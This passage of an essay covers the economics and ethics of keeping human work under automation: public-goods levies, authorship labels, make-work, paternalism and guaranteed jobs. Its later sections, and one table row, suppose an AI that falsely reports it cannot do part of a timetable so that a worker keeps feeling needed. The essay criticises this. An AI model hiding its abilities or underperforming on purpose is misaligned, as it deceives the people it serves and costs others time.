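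If the theatre asks for donations of $2.50, it needs 800 donors. A resident's donation makes a difference only if exactly 799 others give. Even if she thinks each of the others is 80% likely to give, the chance of exactly 799 donations is about 3%. Her $2.50 therefore gets her an expected benefit of about 9 cents. If everyone reasons this way, the theatre closes, although every resident would rather have paid $2.50 than lose it.

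The theatre could promise to return the money unless 800 people give. Nobody would then risk wasting a donation, but a resident who expected 800 others to give could still keep her money and have the theatre too. A compulsory levy of $2 a head would leave everyone $1 better off.

If each resident would pay only $1, the theatre is worth $1,000 a year to them together, and the same levy would leave everyone $1 worse off. Based on residents' preferences alone, the town should then let it close. Ticket sales and the response to the appeal could be the same in both cases, so the theatre's failure doesn't show whether the levy would have made residents better or worse off.

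Residents' reasons for being willing to pay also matter. If part of the $3 reflects a wish that *other people* should watch live actors, that part is an external preference, and a planner may have reason not to count it.

### Employers who would rather keep their staff

Two bakeries share a street, and having human bakers is worth $30,000 a year to each owner. The table gives one owner's annual profit, plus that $30,000 if she keeps her bakers.

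| | Rival keeps his bakers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her bakers | $130,000 | $80,000 |
| She automates | $150,000 | $100,000 |

Whatever her rival does, she does better by automating, because she can cut prices and take some of his customers. The same is true for him. So both automate and end up with $100,000 each, although both would have preferred $130,000 and their old staff.

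This doesn't show that automation was bad for the street as a whole. Customers now pay less for bread, and if they don't care who bakes it, their savings may exceed what the owners and bakers lose. To those customers, an agreement among the owners not to automate would look like a cartel. Customers have a complaint only if they wanted human bakers and lost the chance to pay for them, for instance because there were too few such customers to support a bakery.

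Workers can feel this pressure even where machines do not fully match them. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) argue that "good-enough substitutes" lower the price that human work has to compete with. A worker who uses AI may become more productive but also easier to replace, because others with the same AI can produce similar work. McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that industrialisation generally lowered hand workers' earnings and did not turn them into prized artisans. They expect some human work to fare better this time because AI also competes in markets where people care who made a thing.

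People who like their work can keep doing it longer by accepting less money. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experimental market, 87.5% of the amateur game designers enjoyed the task at least moderately, and 71.5% would pay for a link to their own game. But a trade that survives because its workers enjoy it enough to accept low pay may become open mainly to people with another income.

### Buyers who cannot tell

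In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) restates his argument that buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price for either. If that price is less than a good car is worth to its seller, he keeps it, and only lemons remain for sale.

The same can happen to human work. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a portrait by a person and $10 for one by a machine, and illustrators won't work for less than $24. If buyers can't tell the two apart and believe that half the portraits are human-made, they will pay at most $20. The illustrators stop working and the price falls to $10, even though buyers would have paid $30 for a portrait they knew was human-made. The illustrators can stay only if buyers believe that at least 70% of portraits are human-made, since 0.7 × 30 + 0.3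 × 10 = 24.

This is worse than the market for cars in one respect, because someone who buys a machine-made portrait sold as handmade may never find out, whereas the owner of a defective car soon does. A dishonest portrait seller may therefore keep his reputation.

Many people probably already listen to AI-generated music without knowing it. *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (Sayers, 2026) reports a study in which only 3% of listeners could tell AI music from human music. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet the streaming service Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the people who joined it from other services in October 2026. These are two different groups of people, and Deezer, which promotes its own AI labels, counted the tracks itself.

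Buyers may respond by trusting nobody. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026), describes the risk of a "trust drought" in which audiences distrust text, images and video by default. Even honest human makers would then lose their premium.

The problem affects some kinds of work much more than others. Ana can see that her teacher is human when they are in the same room, and a theatre audience can see the actors. Books, recordings and lessons by video are easier to fake. Buyers also need to care whether a human did the work, and Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers showed no sign that they did.

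### Labels for human work

Most of the new labels are for books. The best known is probably the "Human Authored" mark, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced in January 2025. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that authors certify their own books by signing a legal agreement. The Guild checks their identity and limits how many new titles they can register in a year, but it doesn't vet the books, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to detect AI text. Anyone who misuses the mark risks a lawsuit.

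Britain's Society of Authors started a similar scheme in March 2026. Six months later, more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November, with almost 3,000 members eligible (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026).

The British company Books By People checks more. It works with publishers and reviews each title, using accounts of how the author wrote it, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". Britain's Intellectual Property Office has registered the company's mark, but that doesn't mean the government inspects the books, as the Taiwanese news agency 中央社 points out in *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026). Five publishers had joined by October 2026, and the first marked books were due by the end of the year.

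Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a planned scheme called Authortegrity, in which a program would analyse a text and a person would then verify the result.

| Label | Basis for the claim | AI use it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild (US) | Author's signed agreement and identity check | Spelling, grammar, indexes and a trifling amount of text |
| Society of Authors (UK) | Author's signed declaration | No AI-generated text |
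| Writers' Union of Canada | Author's signed declaration | Assistance such as research and outlining |
| Books By People (UK) | Review of each title and its history | Spelling and formatting |
| Authortegrity (planned) | Text analysis, then human verification | Up to half the content |

### What counts as human-made

The same novel could qualify for some of these labels and not for others. If an AI planned the plot in detail and the author wrote every sentence, the book might qualify for the Canadian label. The American terms originally allowed AI brainstorming and outlining too. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that the Guild removed both words after authors objected that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity. The Guild now accepts AI outlining only "at a very high level". It says that using AI to develop characters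 and plot is against the spirit of the label, but its definition still covers only the text.

McGurk and Khachaturov propose testing for what they call constitutive human presence, meaning that a person's judgement, attention, accountability, authorship or participation is part of what the customer is buying rather than incidental to it. A doctor who signs off an AI's diagnosis passes or fails depending on what the patient is paying for. This is a better test than whether anyone used AI. But two readers may buy the same novel for different reasons, one for its sentences and the other for its plot, so a single label can't give the result for both.

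A label could instead list what people and machines each did. Listeners seem to make such distinctions. In the Deezer survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

However, artists may lose money if they fill in detailed labels honestly. McGurk and Khachaturov cite Mandel and Imas's finding that even minimal AI involvement greatly lowers what people will pay for art. If an illustrator loses most of her premium by admitting that AI suggested a background colour, she has a strong reason not to mention it.

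### How labels fail

A signed promise deters lying only if someone might find out. In the portrait example, a false label adds $20 to the price. If one false label in a hundred is discovered, the penalty for each one discovered has to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. The Guild replies that publishers already rely on authors' promises that their work is original. They do, but a reader can detect plagiarism by finding the copied book, while an author's use of AI may leave no such evidence.

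One of the Canadian scheme's organisers, writing in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), says the label is about "a promise", not proof. A promise may be enough for readers who already trust an author, but it helps a newcomer less, because her readers have no reason to trust her yet.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), compares provenance labels to the hallmarks on silver, which show where and when someone tested the metal. Anyone who doubts a hallmark can test the silver again, but no reliable test of a finished novel shows who wrote it. Books By People looks at drafts as well as the finished text, though an AI that can write a novel can also write drafts of it.

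Stricter checks can harm honest authors. The publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, which Ballard denied (Waring, 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* notes that cancelling a book appears to confirm guilt when the publisher may only have had doubts. The Canadian organiser adds that many early accusations based on AI detectors targeted emerging authors of colour.

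Labels can also protect people who are already established. The Guild's label is free for members but costs others $10 a title. The British and Canadian schemes were at first open only to members, though the Society of Authors wants to admit non-members later. Writers with limited English could face a bigger obstacle than the fee. The Guild's rules exclude a book if AI has rewritten full sentences, even if the story and ideas are all the author's.

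If most human authors labeled their books as human-written, readers would start to assume that a book without the label came from a machine. Authors would then need the label to avoid suspicion, and whoever set the terms for using it would have considerable power over them. Even so, a label is less restrictive than a rule that only humans may write or teach, because people who don't care whether a human did the work can still buy the machine's.

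### Disclosure rules and detection

A rule could instead require makers of AI content to label it, so that human authors would not have to prove anything. The European Union's AI Act includes such requirements, and the EU published a code of practice on how to meet them in June 2026. The Authors Guild also wants AI-generated books labelled and describes its own mark as an interim option for authors.

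Disclosure works well if the person disclosing knows the truth and has to tell it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which some AI systems are good and others are lemons, and concludes that full disclosure solves the problem because users can then choose by true quality. Whoever runs such an experiment knows the quality of each system, but a bookshop doesn't know whether a person or an AI wrote its books, and the sellers most willing to deceive customers are the least likely to label their work. A disclosure rule that only some sellers follow could even help the deceptive ones, because readers might take the absence of an AI label as a sign that a person wrote the book.

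Deezer doesn't depend on sellers' honesty, because it runs its own detection tool. Wendel, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), reports that Deezer has tagged over 14 million albums and that users would be able to hide AI music from their searches before the end of 2026. This filter is a promising remedy as long as the tool keeps up with the music generators, and it leaves everyone else free to listen to what they like. In the survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, which suggests that many people who want labels don't necessarily want to avoid the music.

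Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use. The contract at least gives the publisher a claim against an author who lied, but readers benefit only if the publisher passes the information on.

### Verification as labour infrastructure

McGurk and Khachaturov (May 2026) think that people who design labels for consumers overlook the workers. If human work earns a premium only after someone has verified it, whoever controls the verification can take much of the premium. A platform that certified music teachers, for example, could charge them heavily and keep their records when they left. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat verification as labour infrastructure that workers need to sell their work on fair terms.

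They set out five requirements. Records should cover how people did the work as well as the finished product, and should state who made the final judgement, who is liable and which parts were synthetic. Workers should be able to prove their role without constant monitoring, and to take their records with them to another platform. Independent auditors should check any system that scores workers on how authentically human they seem.

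Portable records would make it easier for a teacher to leave a platform, which would be useful even if human work earned only a small premium. The privacy requirement is harder to combine with reliable proof, because a system that records less is easier to fool. A camera over an illustrator's desk would be good evidence that she drew the portrait, but McGurk and Khachaturov rightly object to that kind of surveillance. They want to record only what is needed to support the worker's claim.

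They expect rich buyers to deal with forgery by relying at first on makers they know, then on certification bodies and trusted brokers as imitation improves. This explains who might check for forgery but not how those checkers would detect a forged record.

They also admit that the market for verified human work may pay well but support few people, and that care workers, many of them low-paid women and migrants, may be unable to afford certification. Public funding could cover the fees, but the premium for human work would still depend on buyers who want it and can pay for it.

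### Who should pay

Labels and pledges cost little to people who don't care about human work, but a levy takes money from them. Suppose 600 residents would each pay $5 a year to keep the theatre, still $3,000 in total, and the other 400 would pay nothing. A levy of $2 a head leaves each of the 600 better off by $3 and each of the 400 worse off by $2. The town gains $1,000 overall, but the 400 can fairly ask why they should pay for entertainment that only their neighbours want.

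One answer is to charge only the people who benefit. If the 600 paid $3.33 each, they would keep the theatre and nobody would lose. Rawls thought intrinsic value alone did not justify subsidising theatres, but he accepted public spending of this kind if people agreed almost unanimously on how to share the cost. It is hard to find out who the 600 are, though, because people who have to pay according to how much they say they care have a reason to say they don't.

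Residents who expect someone else to pay have the opposite incentive, to overstate. People who would pay $1 may tell a surveyor $3 because it costs nothing and sounds generous. Abel and Johnson found a similar gap between what people said about stories by an AI and what they paid. The margin for error is fairly small for the theatre. The levy is a mistake if residents' true average is below $2, so an average answer of $3 is misleading if it overstates the truth by more than half.

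A binding vote on a $2 levy gives people a better reason to be honest, since they will have to pay if it passes. But votes don't measure how much people care. If 600 residents valued the theatre at $2.50 each and the rest at nothing, the levy would pass even though the theatre was worth only $1,500 in total. If 400 valued it at $7 each and the rest at nothing, the levy would fail even though the theatre was worth $2,800.

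Towns face the same difficulties when they fund the arts today. Supporters usually argue that people benefit from a theatre even if they seldom visit it, that subsidies let poorer people attend, and that children learn from seeing plays. They add that a town pays for many things, so a resident who dislikes drama may get a skate park in return. Dividing the budget into vouchers, as Quong's objection to subsidised lessons suggests, would respect people's different tastes. But it would bring back the original problem, because each resident could spend her voucher elsewhere and hope that others saved the theatre.

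Not all of these arguments support *human* actors. If machines could stage plays as well for almost nothing, the arguments from access and education would favour the machines, since more people could afford to go. The case for human actors would then rest on the value residents place on having them and the interests of people who may want them later. Ronald Dworkin, in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985), defended public support for the arts as a way to leave later generations a culture rich in possibilities, without deciding which of those possibilities people should enjoy. Because a tradition of acting is hard to restart, his argument supports keeping some human theatre going somewhere, but it gives weaker support to keeping one in every town.

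## Make-work and paternalism

A resident who objects to paying for a theatre or a cello teacher might call it make-work, meaning that the town is inventing work for people it no longer needs. She might also call it paternalism, meaning that the town shouldn't decide what is good for its residents. An arrangement can deserve either complaint without deserving the other.

### Useless jobs and unwanted jobs

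A job that exists to keep someone occupied is make-work if it costs more than people would pay in total for the result. Suppose a town pays a man $100 a day to sweep up leaves, mainly so that he has something to do, and the residents would pay a total of $70 a day to have the leaves removed. His job is make-work, even though the sweeping is useful. Paying him to dig holes and fill them in again would be an extreme case, because the result would be worth nothing to anyone.

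The $70 doesn't include what the man gains from simply having a job. If it did, a scheme that made its workers happy enough could never be make-work. His gain can still be a good reason for the town to pay for make-work. The cost also depends on what the town would otherwise pay him. If he would receive $60 a day in benefits, employing him costs only $40 more, so the leaves are worth sweeping.

Forcing a person to do useful work is still paternalistic if it is done for his own good. Suppose Luka would rather live on benefits and surf. The benefits office threatens to stop his payments unless he takes a job in a care home, because it thinks regular hours will do him good. The residents need him, so the job isn't make-work, but the office is being paternalistic. The office may also be wrong about what is good for him. The essay *Workfare* rejects on empirical grounds the claim that making people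 work for benefits develops their self-reliance.

The office could argue instead that people who can work have a duty to do so, owed to the taxpayers who support them. That argument isn't paternalistic, because it isn't about Luka's good. But the philosopher Cholbi argues that the vast majority of people in advanced industrialised societies have no duty to work.

Vera's case is the reverse of Luka's. The town museum wants to give her something to do, so it offers to pay her to copy out by hand a catalogue that is already online, and tells her that nobody will read the copy. She accepts because she likes quiet work. The museum has created make-work, but it left the choice to Vera, so she has no complaint, although taxpayers may.

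| Case | Make-work? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Luka's job in the care home | No | Yes |
| Vera's catalogue | Yes | No |
| Digging holes and refilling them | Yes | Only if someone has to do it for his own good |
| A law requiring petrol-station attendants | Yes, if it exists to save jobs and drivers value the service at less than it costs | Only if it exists to protect drivers from their own mistakes |
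| A subsidised choir | Only if it exists to occupy people and too few want to sing or listen | Not towards singers who chose to join |
| An AI that secretly holds back so that people feel needed | Yes, unless people want a person to do the task | Yes |

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, partly on grounds of fire safety. Such a ban is paternalistic if it restricts drivers for their own good, for example to stop careless ones from burning themselves. Restricting them to protect other people at the station or to keep attendants in work isn't paternalism, though doing it to preserve jobs may be unfair to drivers.

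Whether the attendants' jobs are make-work depends on how much drivers value the service. Suppose it adds $2 to the price of each fill-up. Of every 100 drivers, 20 would pay up to $3 to stay in the car and 80 would pay up to 50 cents. Together they value the service at $100 but pay $200 for it. If the law allowed a choice, a station could still serve the 20 at $2 each while the other 80 filled their own tanks. There would be fewer attendants, but their jobs would not be make-work.

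The choir is easier to defend than the law because it takes no option away from anyone. If singers and listeners together value it at more than it costs, it isn't make-work, even if ticket sales don't cover its costs. A wish to sing counts here, unlike the leaf-sweeper's wish for a job, because the singers want this particular activity. If the council started the choir to occupy unemployed people who would rather have had the money, it would be make-work. Quong would find some paternalism even in the popular choir, since the council could have given the residents the money.

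### Can a job given out of kindness give self-respect?

Vera's job gives her an income and some peace and quiet. It may not give her any pride in what she does, and for many people that is one of the main reasons to want a job. In an essay published in 1988, the social theorist Jon Elster objected that guaranteeing people jobs for this reason would defeat its own purpose. His argument has four steps:

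1. The self-respect people get from work depends on other people wanting what they do.
2. If the state creates a job in order to give someone self-respect, the job exists because he needs it, and not because anyone wants the work.
3. He and the people around him know this.
4. So the job can't give him the self-respect that was its purpose.

Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, compares a right to a job with a right to romantic love. People want others to love them, but if someone declared love only out of duty, the words would not give them what they wanted. Similarly, a right to a job might destroy what made the job worth having.

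The first step has some support. The philosopher David Wiggins, quoted in Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common*, thinks the appeal of a right to work lies in the hope that everyone can make "some however slight difference to something that we can care about". In *Selfish Bakers, Caring Nurses?*, Nyborg and Brekke (2008) build an economic model of workers who want to be important to others. It predicts that many people will be worse off when they lose their jobs, even if benefits fully replace their wages. But a job that was important to nobody would not make these workers important to others.

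The second step doesn't hold for many guaranteed jobs. A state can hire a man as a nursing assistant both because he needs a job and because patients need assistants. According to Quartz, Elster thought a right to work would be feasible only with relatively unskilled workers in short, labour-intensive jobs, and that such work would not meet people's desire to contribute to others' lives. That was probably too pessimistic about what a state could organise when he wrote. But as machines take over more tasks, a state will have fewer useful jobs to offer, and the second step will hold for more guaranteed jobs.

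In Desmond's slightly different version of the argument, the problem is that people see a guaranteed job as a handout the worker didn't earn. Desmond calls this conjectural and supports it with research on preferential hiring, where others may assume that the people who benefit are incompetent. That research is about how someone got a job, so it doesn't show what people think of workers whose work nobody wants. The nursing assistant, for example, didn't compete with anyone for his job, but his patients still want the work he does.

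The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whose replies Desmond reports, made a similar point. He thought people's esteem for a worker would probably depend more on what she did in the job than on how she got it. This helps the nursing assistant but not someone who digs holes. Kavka also replied that a job from the state must be a better source of self-esteem than no job at all. That may be so, but someone without a job can at least tell himself that he is looking for one, or that he has better things to do.

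### Other reasons to guarantee work

A job that fails to give self-respect could still serve another purpose. In *Is Work Special?*, Arneson (1990) defends guaranteed jobs for poor people who are able to work but go long periods without finding a job, partly because offering jobs instead of cash screens out what he calls "nonneedy bohemians".

Suppose a town has $1.2 million a year for people without work. Sixty residents can't find a job, and forty others could but prefer to paint. If the town gives cash to anyone who isn't working, each of the hundred gets $12,000. If it offers full-time jobs instead, the painters stay away, and each of the sixty can earn $20,000, ignoring the cost of running the scheme.

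Elster's argument doesn't affect this reason, because the jobs would direct the money to people who need it even if they did nothing for anyone's self-respect. But digging holes would deter the painters as effectively as nursing would, so screening is no reason to make the work useful. It also takes up the sixty's time. If machines made the town rich enough to pay all hundred people $20,000, there would be little point in finding out which of them would rather paint.

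Arneson also denies that able-bodied people must earn their own living in the market to keep their self-respect. If he is right, accepting a guaranteed job need not be humiliating. Elster could agree, since a job can leave someone's self-respect intact without adding to it.

De George (1984), in *The Right to Work*, thinks there is a right to work because every able adult has a right to a role in society, and none is "excess" or "expendable". Welfare keeps people alive, but it doesn't let them take an active, productive part in their community. He doesn't think people need jobs to develop themselves, since they can do that through education and leisure, and much work is stultifying. On his account, someone paid to dig holes as make-work would have a wage but no productive role. Make-work would therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to need this right in a highly automated economy.

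*The Social Basis of Self-Respect* (1998), by Nanna Kildal, uses self-respect to compare a legally binding right to employment with an unconditional basic income. Desmond adds a third possibility, a right to contribute. Desmond defines work as activity that serves other people's interests and earns an income. A contribution also serves other people's interests but need not be paid.

In Desmond's view, a right has to pass two tests. It must promote the interests that justify it, and no less burdensome right may serve those interests equally well. Everyone needs drinking water, but nobody has a right to water from a glacier if a well would do. The right to work fails the second test, because people's self-esteem, the development of their abilities and their ties to others come from contributing, whether or not anyone pays them. A state could therefore give people chances to contribute without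 paying wages, and deal with their need for an income separately.

In an ordinary job, pay is evidence that someone wants the work. A teacher whose customer pays $40 for a lesson knows the customer wants it, while a volunteer may suspect that people are humouring him. But wages from a job guarantee don't provide this evidence, since the state would pay them whether or not anybody wanted the work. So this advantage of ordinary pay gives people little reason to prefer a guaranteed job to a right to contribute.

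A harder problem for Desmond is that a right to contribute doesn't ensure that anyone wants the contribution. Desmond thinks unpaid contributors would face less resentment, because nobody could accuse them of taking money they hadn't earned. This answers the complaint about handouts but not Elster's original argument. If a machine cooks better meals for the old people's lunch club and everyone there would rather eat them, a volunteer cook is as superfluous as a paid one. A volunteer who comes to talk may still be useful, because some members want a person to talk to. In a highly automated town, a right to contribute would therefore be valuable only insofar as people still wanted things from one another.

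### What workers gain from a job

Elster's first step is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. They would have to compare people who know that nobody wants their work with people who know that somebody does. Four recent studies of work and well-being come close to testing the claim but don't quite do so.

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take formal jobs. Some received 450 taka a week, a little over $5, just for answering a short weekly survey. Others earned the same on average by working about three days a week for eight weeks. Each working day, they walked around their part of the camp four times, for about two and a half hours in total, and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. A control group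 received 50 taka a week.

The job raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than people in the control group. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week, and about 70% were willing to work it for nothing. When the researchers offered them up to 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings, to answer a short survey instead, 55% of all the workers still preferred to work for nothing.

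This is strong evidence that people can benefit from a job in ways other than the pay. Hussam and colleagues invented the job for the experiment, but they told all the workers that aid organisations needed accurate data to provide better services. They gave the job a purpose because most work has one. So the experiment shows that an invented job can help workers who believe it is useful, but it doesn't show that people benefit from useless work.

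Some of Hussam and colleagues' findings suggest that Elster's first step is too narrow. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family and of their community. The job raised men's ranking in the family, while cash alone seemed to lower it. Women's ranking rose with either the job or the cash. Once the researchers controlled for people's standing in the family, the job had little effect on their standing in the community. A wife may respect her husband more because he goes out to work and brings home a wage, even if she has no use for his picture sheets. If so, a worker's self-respect may depend on what his family thinks of his having a job, rather than on whether anyone wants the product.

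Hussam and colleagues also cite a study of workers in jobs that sociologists had considered useless or alienating, in which 94% of the workers found their own work meaningful. People may be able to find meaning in useless work, or the sociologists may have been wrong about which work is useless. The second possibility is a reason to hesitate before calling another person's job make-work.

The second study took place in Marienthal, Austria, where researchers famously studied the unemployed residents after the factory closed in the Great Depression. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated a scheme that from 2020 to 2024 guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier, so that they could compare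 people already working with people still waiting.

The scheme gave participants more income and security. It also gave them more structure to their days, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others. These gains largely lasted in later years. Everyone in town could have known that the jobs came from a guarantee, so the result counts against the claim that people can't take pride in a job the state gave them. Unlike the experiment in Bangladesh, however, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of working from those of earning more.

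The Marienthal jobs also had a purpose. Most participants worked for a social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents, among other things. The organisers tried to make the work productive and to suit each person's experience, and participants could propose their own projects. Kasy and Lehner don't report what the furniture and gardens were worth to the town, so some of the jobs may have been make-work in the same sense as the leaf-sweeper's. The scheme temporarily raised public spending by 28%, but participants' incomes rose by as much as it cost, so the extra spending wasn't lost to administration.

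Participants were free to turn down the jobs, and nobody who received an offer after the training did so. But they first had to attend an information event and about eight weeks of training or risk losing their benefits. If the employment service made them attend for their own good, that requirement was paternalistic.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review for Google DeepMind by Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), compares several groups of people who don't have or don't need an ordinary job. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working after they won, so many people want to work even when they hardly need the money. But their employers and customers presumably still wanted their work, so the finding may not extend to make-work.

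Government employment in the Gulf states may be the review's closest example of work that nobody needs. In 2001, most of these countries employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, often with light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. This would count somewhat against Elster's argument if many of them knew they had little to do. But their jobs also paid better and were more secure, and Chan and colleagues don't say how many of the jobs were superfluous. They also warn that citizens can become dependent on a state that supplies their jobs.

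Evidence about volunteers fits Elster's first step better. Older people benefit from as little as an hour of volunteering a week, and they benefit more if they feel appreciated. This suggests that a few hours of wanted work might do more good than a full-time job that nobody cares about. People can also do well without any job. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, and in some studies unemployed people become happier when they reach retirement age and are no longer expected to work, even though their income and daily routine stay the same. Some of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from other people's expectations, and a society could reduce it by changing those expectations instead of inventing jobs.

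Chan and colleagues' most consistent finding is that people who retired voluntarily are healthier in body and mind than people whose employers or circumstances forced them to retire. The evidence concerns people forced out of work, but it should still make the benefits office less sure that pushing Luka into work will do him good.

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers valued their job for its own sake, a group Jacobs calls intrinsic, and about a quarter worked mainly for the pay and benefits. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if that income were 120% of their salary.

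Jacobs's intrinsic group includes people who value feeling that they contribute to society, as well as people who enjoy learning or having a purpose. Those who care about contributing might lose interest if they learned that their work contributed nothing, so the finding is weaker evidence than it first seems that many people would happily do work nobody needs. When Jacobs asked what people would do with a guaranteed income if they could no longer do their job, 57% of the intrinsic group chose volunteering or caring for others.

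Another of Jacobs's results hints at the same thing. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in that belief. The drop was steeper among intrinsically motivated workers than among people who worked mainly for money. Perhaps people who love a job find it less satisfying once they think a machine could do it. But people who expect to lose a job anyway may also be more willing to accept money to leave it, and Jacobs warns that the survey can't establish causation.

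Researchers could test Elster's first step directly by hiring two groups to do the same job for the same wage, using only one group's results, and telling both groups whose results were used. If the group whose results were not used gained just as much self-respect, that self-respect would not depend on anyone wanting the work. None of these studies made that comparison, so they give good reason to offer people useful work but little reason to offer them useless work.

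### An AI that pretends to need help

Elster's argument depends on people knowing why the job exists, and an AI might be able to hide that from them. Suppose the system that plans services for Ana's town can draw up the bus timetable in a second. Marek has written the timetable for years and is proud of it. The system falsely reports that it can't handle school holidays and leaves those weeks to him so that he will go on feeling needed. His timetables work, but on 20 days a year a thousand passengers each wait three minutes longer than they would with the system's timetable, a total of 1,000 hours a year.

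Passengers want a timetable but don't care who writes it, so Marek's part in it is make-work. The arrangement is also paternalistic towards Marek, because the system deceives him for his own good without his consent. The passengers' complaint is that the system makes them wait for Marek's good rather than their own, which is more like a secret tax than paternalism.

Desmond considers an objection close to this case. If people only need to believe that they contribute, a society could save money by misleading them into thinking that useless activities have social value. Desmond's first reply is that it will always be fairly clear whether an activity serves anyone's interests. That is true of digging holes, but Marek's timetable does get people to work. If the AI hides its abilities, he can't see how well it would have done without him.

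The second reply is that if such a deception succeeded, it might still give people what they need. Self-esteem may depend only on others esteeming what we do, and not on whether we contribute anything of objective value. This seems to allow the AI to keep deceiving Marek, who does get compliments about his timetable. Yet Marek probably wants to be useful as well as to feel useful. On Parfit's Success Theory, the deception doesn't fulfill his wish to be needed, just as an imitation teacher wouldn't fulfill Ana's wish for a human one. He also loses the chance to decide what to do about the machine. He might have moved to a job where people do need him, or kept writing timetables as a hobby and let the passengers use better ones.

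The deception could also harm workers in other jobs. If the town found out about Marek, a nurse who checks an AI's prescriptions might start to wonder whether the AI makes mistakes on purpose to give her something to catch. She may be saving lives, but she could no longer be sure. Illustrators lose their premium when portrait buyers can't tell human work from a machine's. Similarly, workers whom people really need would lose some of their pride because they couldn't tell their own jobs from Marek's.

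People often pretend to need one another's help. A grandmother may ask her grandson to mend a phone that she could mend herself, but she probably does want his company, so he is right to feel wanted even though he is mistaken about the reason. The system's lie to Marek isn't based on anyone in his town wanting his company or anything else from him. The grandmother also misleads only one boy, whereas a widely used AI could mislead millions of people, none of whom could check with anyone who knew the truth.

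### Who set the limit, and who knows about it

An AI can hold back without deceiving anyone. A woman who sets a chess program to beginner level knows that it could easily beat her. She doesn't know which of its moves are deliberately weak, and she doesn't want to. She chose this arrangement and can change the setting whenever she likes. Marek could make a similar arrangement if he knew what the system could do. He might ask it to leave the school holidays to him and not to show him its own version.

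Marek's choice differs from the chess player's because other people, the passengers, would lose 1,000 hours. People can set limits for themselves only where they bear the burden themselves. Otherwise they need the agreement of whoever does bear it, which in Marek's case means the passengers or a council that acts for them.

A limit may also get in the way of the person who set it. Suppose Ana tells her assistant not to suggest a fingering for a difficult passage until she has tried for ten minutes, and then asks for one after three. Refusing isn't obviously paternalistic, since she agreed to it in advance and set the limit for moments like this one. But she may have since learned that she is performing the piece tonight. She could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand how hard the limit should be to lift, for instance by allowing herself to cancel it with an hour's notice. If the assistant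 made it harder to lift than she had asked, the limit would no longer be entirely her own.

Groups can limit themselves too. A chess club that bans computers binds only its members, and anyone who doesn't like the rule can play somewhere else, but a law that requires petrol-station attendants binds every driver in the state, including those who voted against it. A majority may be entitled to impose that limit for a good enough reason, but it can't defend the law by saying that people are free to give up a convenience. Without the law, drivers who want an attendant could still give up self-service at any station that offers both.

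Demand for human work can also be manufactured. The attendants' customers have to pay for service because the law forbids the alternative, and the passengers rely on Marek because the system lied about the alternative. In Bostrom's example of the pledge, Cleo created a need so that Ben could meet it. We can test whether a demand is manufactured by asking if it would survive once people knew the facts and were free to choose. Most of the demand for attendants would disappear.

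By this test, people's tastes can be real even if somebody set out to create them. Suppose a school takes its pupils to concerts, hoping they will grow up to love live music. Some of them do, and at thirty they buy tickets although they could listen to machines for free. The musicians who play for them are not doing make-work, because although the school encouraged the demand, it doesn't have to keep anyone ignorant or take away the alternatives to sustain it.

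Openness has a drawback for Marek. Suppose the council tells everyone what the system can do, and the residents still vote to let him keep the school holidays. If they like having someone to talk to who knows the routes and will listen when a bus doesn't come, they want something from him, and he can be proud of providing it. If they voted out of pity, nobody has deceived or overruled him, but he knows that pity is why he still has the job, and Elster's argument applies to him.

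## What an AI acting for people should do

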